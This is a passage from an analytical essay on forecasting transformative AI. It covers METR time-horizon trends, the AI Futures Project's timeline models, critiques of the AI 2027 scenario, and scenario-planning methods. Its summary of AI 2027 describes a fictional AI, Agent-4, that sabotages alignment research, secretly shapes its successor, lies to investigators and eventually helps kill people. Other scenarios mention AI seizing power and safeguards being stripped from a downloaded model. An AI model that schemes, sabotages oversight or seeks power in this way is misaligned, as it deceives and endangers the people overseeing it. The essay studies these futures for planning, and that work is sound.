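Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details could help other companies go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. So a real Magma might know it was a year away, while the governments and rivals it wanted to coordinate with had to take its word for it. A 2026 version of the nearcast should include this problem, because a company asking others to accept a delay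 would have to decide how much evidence to show them.

### If AI changes other things first

Karnofsky assumed that little else would change before transformative AI. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that the best preparations depend heavily on what AI transforms first, and compares three possible sequences of events.

| What happens first | The world when AGI arrives | What to work on now |
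|---|---|---|
| A "silent intelligence explosion": AI has modest effects until it suddenly begins to improve itself very fast | Much like today's | Automating safety research and preparing a coordinated slowdown |
| A "turbocharged economy": AI speeds up growth and research in many industries | Richer but perhaps in turmoil, with mass redundancies and different people in power | Legal and technical rules for AI agents, and a healthy balance of power |
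| "Epistemics first": AI changes how people find information, decide and coordinate | Better at large-scale agreements, or badly misled by its AI systems | Ambitious plans for coordination, and ways to tell which AI tools deserve trust |

Magma's situation resembles the first row. In the second row, its leaders might face a government that had already spent years regulating capable AI agents. In the third, they might have AI tools that could show each signatory whether the others were complying, which could make a much longer delay practical. A planner who relied on the nearcast alone might spend years preparing for slow, mistrustful negotiations that better tools would have made unnecessary.

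Forethought thinks people overrate the silent path, partly because it is the easiest to picture. Technologies rarely improve in large jumps, and existing AI already seems close to being able to transform other parts of life. However, other people would pay less attention to AI safety on the silent path, so each person's work on it might count for more. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Unreleased models produced much of the speed-up at Anthropic, which fits the silent path, but the attention AI now gets from presidents and at summits does not.

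People may also be able to change the order. A mutual delay that stops companies from training stronger models, but lets them keep selling the ones they have, would give the economy and public institutions time to adapt first. Someone who thinks the silent path is the most dangerous one therefore has a reason to sign, even if safety researchers learn little during the six months. The argument is weaker if companies use their existing models during the delay to prepare a faster restart.

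Forethought suggests working out the likely order of changes by comparing what each requires technically, how much investment it attracts, and how long people would take to adopt it. AI tools for verifying an agreement, for example, may need no major technical advance, but they have few paying customers, and rival governments would take time to trust them. Unless someone funds them early, they could easily arrive after the systems they are meant to monitor.

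### From 16 hours to a working month

A nearcast doesn't include a forecast of when its assumptions will come true. For that, many researchers use METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks the time horizons of AI systems. METR gives the systems tasks that skilled people have also done, then fits a curve relating each system's chance of success to how long the tasks took people. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success. In the spring of 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

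Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours is a 10.4-fold increase, or about 3.4 doublings. How long that takes depends on the doubling time, for which METR (2026) published several figures in January. The figure for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days only because METR had changed its set of tasks.

| Doubling time | What the figure describes | Months from 16 hours to 167 | Months from 32 hours to 167 |
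|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 10 | 7 |
| Four months | A common estimate later in 2026 | 13 to 14 | 9 to 10 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, new tasks | 15 | 10 |
| 165 days | Models since 2023, old tasks | 18 | 13 |
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | 22 | 15 |

The last column matters because 16 hours was a lower bound. METR had too few long tasks to measure anything above that reliably. If the true figure was 32 hours, the trend would reach one month one doubling period sooner.

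Even the measurements below the limit are rough. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The top of that range is 3.5 doublings above the bottom, slightly more than the number of doublings between 16 hours and a working month. A trend fitted to many models is more certain than the measurement of any one model, but a forecast that starts from the latest model alone includes all of that measurement's error.

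On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to a secondhand account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from a 40-hour week to a working month would take 2.1 doublings, or seven to eight months at that rate.

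The new figure also provides a rough test of the earlier calculation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that reached about a week, came out five months after Mythos Preview. Five months of growth from 16 hours would give 27 hours with a doubling every 196 days, 38 with one every four months, and about 52 with one every 89 days. The middle figure is closest to the measured one, which is encouraging for people who use the trend. But METR changed the tasks in between, and the 16-hour starting point was a minimum, so the result doesn't rule out the other rates.

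### Whose hours, and on which tasks?

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50 percent horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies. A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of almost two working months on the first kind and five to eight hours on the second.

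In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a much larger gap when he requires reliability. He estimates from company data that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizon he gets by extending METR's trend is 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure, and he argues that the gap is growing.

Some of this gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled people. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field could be as much as ten times faster, so a week of a generalist's work might take half a day for the researcher who would normally do it. A tenfold speedup would still leave about a threefold difference, and it can't explain why the gap would grow.

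OpenAI's own figures show fast progress at lower success rates. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October 2026. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents did better in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length they could handle at that success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam could still be right about reliability, because AI may be improving quickly at long tasks that it sometimes fails but slowly at doing short ones almost every time.

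AI systems also remain weak at judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI ability and found none of the results useful. A one-month time horizon could be enough to transform AI research if the work mostly requires long stretches of checkable coding, but even a one-year horizon could leave people in charge if it mostly requires choosing the right experiment.

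### Coding speed and revenue as further inputs

The AI Futures Project used to base its forecasts on time horizons. It tries to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters picked the time horizon they thought such a system would need. Their model converted that time horizon into effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and projected when a company would have enough.

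Nobody knows which time horizon to use as a threshold. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered one threshold from three years of work to one, which by itself brings the forecast date forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months.

People also disagree about whether the doublings will speed up. If each doubling takes four months, going from 16 hours to a working year takes 28 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, it takes 21 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40. Assuming this speedup is mathematically convenient for someone who thinks AI will eventually manage tasks of any length, but the data so far can't show whether it is true.

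In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other inputs in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The one they trust most is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They subtract one from it, so that zero means no speed-up, and assume the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows how the date moves when one of his guesses changes.

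| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |

The method's main attraction is that the threshold matters much less than it does for time horizons. The present uplift matters more, and it is hard to measure. The two lowest values come from a METR study that found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The uplift reported in surveys of Anthropic's staff rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the median of a group chosen for heavy use of the company's coding tool and the second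 is a geometric mean. Employees may also overstate how much their own company's product helps them.

The other new input is the leading AI developer's revenue. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability and has lately risen by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder, then work out when the leading developer's revenue would reach that level. They expect revenue growth to slow to between five and seven times a year. At six times a year, another tenfold rise takes 15 months instead of 12. Revenue is easy to count, but it depends on prices, competitors and how many chips a company uses to serve customers, as well as on AI ability.

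All these dates are based on developers going as fast as they technically can. A six-month mutual delay wouldn't necessarily push them back by six months, because companies might keep buying chips during the pause and catch up afterwards. The August model simulates the leading company's training runs, so it can at least estimate the effect of policies that reduce the available computing power.

### When three methods give the same date

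The three inputs gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Sarma and colleagues reason similarly about the whole field. They think the evidence is stronger because expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, but they add that all the methods have significant limitations.

Agreement between methods is much weaker evidence when they can all be wrong for the same reason. If three forecasts each have a typical error of 12 months and their errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of about 7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of about 11 months, so the second and third forecasts add almost no accuracy.

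All three August methods use the same projections of computing power and algorithmic progress, so a collapse in data-centre investment would make all three dates too early. The same few people also chose the numbers for all three. They admit that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at results while choosing. Lifland did look at the results of a simplified uplift model, though, before setting his own uplift values.

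They also made a fourth comparison, with their own 2025 scenario AI 2027. Events seemed to be moving at about 75 percent of the scenario's pace, which would bring an Automated Coder in mid-2027, or in early 2028 if the pace were 60 percent. Kokotajlo saw this as further agreement. But the scenario and the estimate of how fast events were following it both came from people with the same general picture of AI progress, so this comparison isn't independent either.

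Despite this agreement, METR's report on Anthropic surprised the forecasters less than three months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers, in 2027.

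One of their November methods kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up had reached 1.7 by then. This gave a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Fewer than 4% of even the most aggressive August simulations would pass that filter, so the result comes from unusual simulations by a model that had just failed. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. Their simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and several rely on Anthropic's figures about itself or on METR's redacted report.

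Other readers of the same evidence changed their views less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and warns against reacting too strongly to the exact points on Anthropic's graph. Analysts also disagree about what caused the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it, while Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. If they are right, progress could slow when spending slows.

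A better test would use evidence that different people collected at a different company. OpenAI's record of completed research tasks comes closest, because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's surveys or METR's tasks. It shows that OpenAI's agents improved rapidly but still needed help with more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October. Someone deciding about the mutual delay could reasonably plan for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 without treating it as the most likely outcome.

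## Writing one detailed scenario

Writing out a single future in full, with dates, numbers and decisions, is one way to study questions that a forecast date for the first superhuman AI researcher doesn't answer. These include who will own that AI, who will try to steal it and what people will do if it misbehaves. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, AI Futures Project, April 2025). It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as AI progress speeds up dramatically in 2027. It has two endings, one in which AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030 and one in which people keep control.

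### Write it, scrap it and start again

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting from the present. After covering the period up to mid-2025, the writers asked what would happen next, and continued this way until they reached an ending. They had no particular ending in mind, and they scrapped the draft and started over many times until they found the ending plausible. They then returned to a decision in October 2027 and wrote a second branch, which was harder because it began in a difficult situation and they wanted it to end well.

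Always choosing the most likely next event would produce a misleadingly uneventful story. As Lifland explains in Filan's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an extraordinary event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month would never appear. But if there are ten such events, about five should happen within two years. A realistic story therefore needs some surprises, even though each one is unlikely in any given month. Lifland suspects the AI 2027 team included too few, although adding more would have made the scenario easier to criticize.

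AI 2027 relies heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores for its account of 2025 and 2026. The scenario also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises in which people played the decision-makers, comments from more than 100 people, and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. Separate studies cover computing power, security, timelines, takeoff and the goals that AI systems might develop.

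These studies shaped the story to very different degrees. The team did most of the computing forecast early and copied its numbers into the text. For AI goals, they listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely, though Lifland remembers giving it only about a 10 or 20 percent chance. The timelines and takeoff studies came later, when moving the main events by a year would have meant rewriting much of the story. They influenced the spacing between milestones but served mostly to explain the team's reasoning. The overall timing matches Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began, so readers shouldn't treat it as a model's output.

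### From automated coding to a 6–4 vote

The story's main causal chain is that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A progress multiplier measures this speedup. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and extra computing power accounts for the rest. AI doesn't speed up the growth in computing power during these months. The last column of the table applies this split.

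| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Progress on algorithms | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a fast but scatterbrained coder | 1.5 times normal | 1.25 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as top experts at running experiments | 3 times | 2 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 times | 2.5 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, now doing most of the research | 10 times | 5.5 times |
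| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 times | 25.5 times |

The multipliers are small relative to the size of the AI workforce. In March, OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times faster, because experiments still need computing power and extra coding helps less and less.

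AI 2027 estimates the time between two milestones from how long people alone would need and how much AI would speed them up. Suppose people would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. If AI makes the work ten times faster on average, the step takes about five months, as it does in the story. If AI makes it only three times faster, the step takes 16 months and ends in the summer of 2028. A sceptic can therefore accept that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and still reject almost everything the story describes after that.

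Competition with China makes the scenario's final decision harder. In mid-2026 China's leading AI company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and by the autumn DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research, and a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government sets up an Oversight Committee that includes OpenBrain's leaders. The safety team asks the committee to stop using Agent-4, but others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that stopping would sacrifice America's lead.

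In *AI 2027*'s race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4's interests, and politicians come to depend on the new system's advice. By 2030 the AI systems can manage without people, and they release a biological weapon.

*AI 2027* reaches its slowdown ending if two committee members change their minds, which makes the vote 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain then cuts off the private channel between copies of Agent-4. Outside experts question the copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut them down. The replacement, Safer-1, thinks in English that people can check, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President sells the company most of its American rivals' computing power. *AI 2027* doesn't recommend this course. A later scenario by the same authors,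 *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes a future they would want.

### What the authors found by filling in the gaps

Writing out how a policy would happen can expose gaps in one that sounded complete. Lifland told Filan that he and his coauthors tried for some time to write a slowdown in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but couldn't make one seem realistic because the geopolitical assumptions were too hard to justify. In the published version, the slowdown succeeds partly by luck, because the researchers have little time to test whether their fixes work.

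Anyone proposing a six-month mutual delay would need to write the chapter that the authors couldn't, explaining why DeepCent also stops and how each side knows that the other has. However, much of the difficulty comes from earlier choices in the story, especially the theft and the two-month gap. An agreement might be easier to imagine if the companies signed it before either country had a superhuman coder.

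The slowdown branch includes negotiations over a pause. The easiest agreement to verify would be for both countries to switch off their chips while inspectors watch, but it would also be extremely expensive. Each side would expect the other to hide a few data centres. A hidden site with 5 percent of a country's former computing power could do research only about 5 percent as fast, so in six months it would make about as much progress as the country used to make in nine days. That seems tolerable for a short delay, but over many years the country that was better at hiding chips would gain an advantage. In the story, AI systems are confident that monitoring devices attached to chips could work, but neither government trusts them enough, and the talks fail.

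Detail also forces the authors to give every actor a reason for what it does, which a trend line for American AI progress would leave out. China's leaders believe that they can probably steal OpenBrain's model only once, because OpenBrain will then improve its security. They have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model that they may be unable to steal.

The order of events can also matter. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a more engaging style, points out that in the story AI masters hacking before bioweapons. Governments would therefore face hard security questions early and might have some rules in place before the more lethal danger arrived.

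Filling in the gaps also gives critics something specific to attack. In the race ending, people who lose their jobs are happy about it because governments share the wealth generously. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts thought this absurd and expected that mass unemployment would lead voters in both parties to make shutting down the AI companies their main demand. If so, public anger might stop the race before the AI systems could survive without people.

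### How the predictions have done

In 2021, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a predecessor to AI 2027 that laid out a scenario for the following five years. More than a year before ChatGPT's release, he foresaw that models would write out their reasoning step by step, that some training runs would cost $100 million, and that the United States would restrict chip exports to China.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also lists Kokotajlo's mistakes. The export controls came in late 2022, not mid-2024 as he predicted, and AI first beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. The rise in AI propaganda that he predicted didn't happen. The scenario's overall record is impressive for the period, but a colleague compiled it, and Kokotajlo became well known partly because the scenario had done well. If dozens of people had written scenarios in 2021, the best of them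 might have looked prophetic by luck.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the newer scenario themselves in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). For 15 quantitative predictions about 2025, they estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the story, where 1 meant on pace and 0.5 meant half as fast. They averaged the scores across categories of predictions and got an overall pace of about 65 percent. At that pace, an event the story places 20 months after publication would happen after about 31 months.

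A simple average of the 15 scores would have been 75 percent. The authors preferred to average the categories because seven of the predictions were about computing power, and they were less sure what AI would be able to do with a given amount of it. By August 2026 they had raised their overall estimate to about 75 percent. The table compares some of the predictions with what happened.

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
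|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Lead over other American companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that respondents to a 2025 survey also overestimated the SWE-bench score and underestimated the companies' combined revenue by about half.

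A scenario's grade depends heavily on which curve graders use for comparison. METR's 80 percent time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical AI 2027-speed run of the authors' timelines model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

Few outsiders have graded the scenario. Apolo, a company blog, mentions a public tracker run by enthusiasts. Second Thoughts reused the authors' own grades but argued that the most important prediction was how much AI would speed up AI research, which had scored only 17 percent. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the score was low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of what the speed-up had been in early 2025. If the scenario has the speed-up rising from 1.3 to 1.5, for example, and it actually rises from 1.14 to 1.34, the increase is as large as predicted, but measured from the scenario's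 starting point only a fifth of it has happened. Second Thoughts added corrections.

This may turn out to be one of the better predictions. In the story, the speed-up reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026, and in November the forecasters inferred a figure of 1.7 from METR's report on Anthropic. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, because the story's figure covers only algorithms and other software research.

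The leading American company has only a very small lead over the others, which could change the plot. OpenBrain's committee worries mainly about China because its American rivals are months behind. If OpenBrain led them by only a few weeks, it would need their agreement before it could safely slow down. An average pace of 65 or 75 percent doesn't reveal this kind of error.

Good grades for the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027* are also weak evidence that its 2027 predictions are right. *AI 2027* describes its forecasts as much better grounded up to the end of 2026, after which AI's effect on its own development makes straight trend lines less useful. A commenter at Second Thoughts complained that the scenario is two stories, an ordinary one followed by a sudden leap, and that getting the first right doesn't support the second. The claims about alignment are even harder to check. A reader of *Grading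 AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade the statement that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

### Ten likely steps make an unlikely story

If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once all the earlier ones have, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. Adding a specific set of goals for the story's AI, with a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right, lowers the total to 1 or 2 percent. The NESS (2026), a blog, similarly found the basic elements of AI 2027 individually plausible but the whole scenario unlikely.

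An ending can be much more likely than the story that leads to it. If the ending needs only six of the ten steps, its probability rises to 26 percent, and other routes to it would raise that further. For example, OpenBrain might keep using Agent-4 even if the Chinese theft failed, because it feared an American rival. Readers can't work out the ending's probability because AI 2027 doesn't state how likely each step is or which ones are essential. Including this information would make a scenario much easier to use in planning.

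Kokotajlo accepts that the real future will differ from the story in many ways. He told Lawfare that with infinite time the team would have portrayed a range of futures. Lifland argues that although vague claims are more likely to be true, a specific one gives other people something to correct or build on. This is a good reply when the lesson also holds in similar futures. The exact month of the theft offers no such lesson, but the size of a company's lead does, because a company two months ahead will have little time to test a repair to its AI, whatever goals the AI turns out to have.

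Critics have also called the scenario science fiction. Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun that the team chose the events as their best guess and that Alexander only made the writing more entertaining afterwards. That answers the charge of inventing events for effect, but a vivid story can still seem more likely than its steps justify, an effect psychologists have studied in experiments.

### Why the title says 2027

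The authors' modal year for AGI, the single year they considered most likely, was 2027. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were later, but many readers took the title to mean that they expected AGI in 2027.

The modal, or most likely, year in an AGI forecast can be well before the median year. Suppose the chance that AGI arrives is 3 percent for 2026, 17 percent for 2027, 14 percent for 2028, 11 percent for 2029 and 9 percent for 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The modal year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 20 percent, and the median year is 2030. Alexander similarly described AI 2027 as about an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that he gave events roughly a 20 percent chance of moving at least that quickly.

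Between the start of the project and publication, Kokotajlo's median for the explosion of AI progress moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept the original date because 2027 was still the year he considered most likely and, as Alexander admits, because changing it would have been annoying. Detailed scenarios are harder to update than models, where a modeller can change one number and run the model again, because moving a story by a year means changing elections, chip supplies and everyone's reactions.

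The authors added a clarification to the website in November 2025, and the AI Futures Project published a longer one in January 2026. If 2027 ends without AGI, many people will still conclude that the forecast failed, although the authors thought AGI would probably not arrive by then.

### The curve behind the date

In 2025 the blogger titotal published a critique of the timelines model that accompanied the story. One of its main criticisms was of the assumption that the doublings of AI's time horizon might speed up. If each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed percentage, the horizon becomes infinite on the same date whether AI can now do tasks of one second or one hour. The forecast depends mostly on that percentage, which nobody has measured well. In the earlier example, where it was 10 percent, the date was 40 months away. At 5 percent it would be 80 months away, and at 1 percent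 400.

Lifland had put 45 percent of the weight on curves whose doublings speed up, 45 percent on steady doubling and 10 percent on a slowdown. He told Filan that he thought the doublings ought to speed up but didn't know of much empirical support, so he gave the two main possibilities equal weight.

He still defends the general shape. An AI that is better than the best people at every task should handle tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. He doubts that the trend would jump there all at once. To choose the rate, he asked himself how much harder it is to go from one-minute to five-minute tasks than from 100-year to 500-year tasks. He answered before checking what his answer implied for the model's settings, and he also gave a little weight to past data. He names the difficulty of choosing the curve's shape as one of the two biggest limitations of using time horizons.

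In July 2025 the authors reported changes to the model that made its median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. Their newer model puts about 90 percent weight on doublings that get easier, but with a wide range of rates, some almost indistinguishable from steady doubling. The criticism seems right about the original model, whose dates depended largely on judgement. It weakens the story less, because Kokotajlo had chosen the approximate date before the model existed.

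However, moving the whole story back by a year and a half wouldn't be enough. If the superhuman coder arrives late, Lifland expects that each advance requires more computing power and better algorithms than he had assumed, so the later steps would probably take longer too. The nine months between a superhuman coder and superintelligence might become several years, giving the Oversight Committee much more time to investigate Agent-4 before voting.

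### If AI is a normal technology

Other critics reject the scenario's events as well as its dates. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society gradually. Readers at Second Thoughts discussed a version of this view, which holds that AI's test results will carry over poorly to real work and that organisations will be slow to adopt even useful systems. It also holds that AI won't become radically superhuman, because even a genius has to learn by trial and error in a complicated world.

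On this view, OpenBrain could have a superhuman coder in March 2027 and still be far from superintelligence that December. Society would have years to adapt to each new system, so a mutual six-month delay in training would achieve little.

The two groups wrote a joint essay in 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They therefore mainly disagree about whether and when it will arrive.

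This makes it hard to tell in advance who is right. Second Thoughts first wrote that the two views make the same predictions until strong AGI exists, then softened this after Lifland objected. Lifland expects useful evidence to appear earlier but worries that it may not be conclusive enough to change people's minds. The two sides already interpret the AI companies' fast-growing revenue differently. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat it as evidence that businesses are adopting AI quickly, while Second Thoughts considers it extremely high for such a young technology but low for systems as capable as the test scores suggest.

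The first link in OpenBrain's causal chain, from automated coding to faster research, may be a better test. In the story, progress on algorithms is four times as fast as normal when AI fully automates coding and ten times as fast three months later. If a real company automates nearly all its coding and its research is still only twice as fast as normal a year later, the rest of the story will be very hard to defend.

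## Building a set of contrasting scenarios

A company that planned only for AI 2027 would prepare for a close race with China and for an AI system that sabotages safety research. It would have little idea what to do if progress stalled, or if criminals downloaded powerful, publicly available models. Writing several contrasting scenarios shows which parts of a plan depend on one scenario coming true. For example, the slowdown in AI 2027 has to be short because DeepCent, the Chinese competitor, is only two months behind, but a mutual delay might last much longer if the nearest developer outside the agreement were two years behind.

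The best-known early set of scenarios came from the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack led the work and described it in a 1985 article. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) reports that in the early 1970s Shell's planners wrote a family of scenarios, ranging from one in which oil-producing states restricted supply to one with no crisis and continued growth. When the embargo came in October 1973, Shell's managers had already thought through a disruption. The scenarios dealt with producers' revenues and oil supply, so the planners could prepare for a disruption without foreseeing the war that set off the embargo. The story comes mainly from people who worked at Shell, though, and one success can't show how often the method helps.

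### Crossing two uncertainties

To build a simple set of scenarios, analysts list the forces that could shape the outcome and score each for impact and uncertainty. They pick two that score highly on both, combine two possible outcomes of each to get four futures, and write a story for each future. For the mutual six-month delay, invented scores from 1 to 5 might look like this.

| Driving force | Impact | Uncertainty |
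|---|---|---|
| Whether auditors can detect a secret training run | 5 | 5 |
| How far the nearest outsider trails | 5 | 4 |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | 4 | 4 |
| How many advanced chips companies will own next year | 4 | 2 |
| What the public thinks of AI companies | 2 | 4 |

Chip supply matters a lot but is fairly predictable, so it should be the same in all four scenarios. Combining the top two forces gives these four cells.

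| | Outsider more than a year behind | Outsider a few months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors can detect secret training | The delay holds, and the signatories discuss extending it | The signatories comply, and the outsider overtakes them |
| Auditors can't detect it | The signatories suspect one another more than the outsider | The agreement collapses within weeks |

Each cell gives only a theme, so the writer still has to explain how the world got there and what happens next. In the top-right cell, for instance, the writer must decide whether the signatories resume training early or try to bring the outsider into the agreement.

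All four stories leave out how much AI speeds up research, which ranked a close third. If AI made research ten times faster, an outsider that kept working for six months would make as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. A one-year lead would then offer little protection, and the two cells on the left would look much more like those on the right.

### Five futures with two endings each

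*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios from the centre's project "Advanced AI: Possible Futures". It introduces them through two key variables. The first is whether AI that automates research produces rapid growth in capability, or progress is gradual and leads to narrower tools. The second is whether development is centralised under one dominant actor or spread across several competitors.

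| Scenario | What happens | Two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow roles | Cheap, widely shared tools, or a wave of cyberattacks using freely available models |
| Big AI | A few companies sell capable AI agents and tighten their hold on the market | Growth driven by AI workers, or companies that even governments can't challenge |
| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows development | Steady progress under control, or an unstable pause that gives way to competition |
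| Arms Race | State-backed projects compete for a decisive advantage | War after an invasion of Taiwan, or a lasting standoff |
| Takeoff | AI research accelerates until AI far surpasses people | AI systems seize power, or many developers share the frontier |

The two variables help readers find their way around the five scenarios, but with two values each they make only four combinations. Progress is gradual in Plateau and Big AI and faster in the other three, which differ largely in how governments and developers respond. The Centre for Future Generations explains in its account of the method that the set was developed from nine yes-or-no factors rather than from these two variables.

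The largest training run at first grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau, 3 in Big AI, 3.25 in Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5 in Takeoff. That factor then shrinks over time, at a rate of 0.7 in Plateau and 0.9 in Takeoff. If each year's factor is the previous one multiplied by that rate, the largest training run grows about fivefold in three years in Plateau and 31-fold in Takeoff.

The scenarios also include projected scores on RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research tasks on which 1 equals a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. It typically rises by 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the gradual scenarios and by 0.2 to 0.25 in the fast ones. At those rates, it would reach 1.7, roughly the test's estimated maximum, after four or five years in a fast scenario and more than nine in a gradual one. The projections illustrate the scenarios but weren't used to derive them, so they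 aren't separate evidence that the scenarios are right.

A single event can decide how a scenario ends. In Plateau, the company FrontierAI bets on one last training run in 2027, with five times more computing power than any public model has used. If the run disappoints, AI shares crash and people carry on using the tools they have. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and within months a group removes that model's safeguards.

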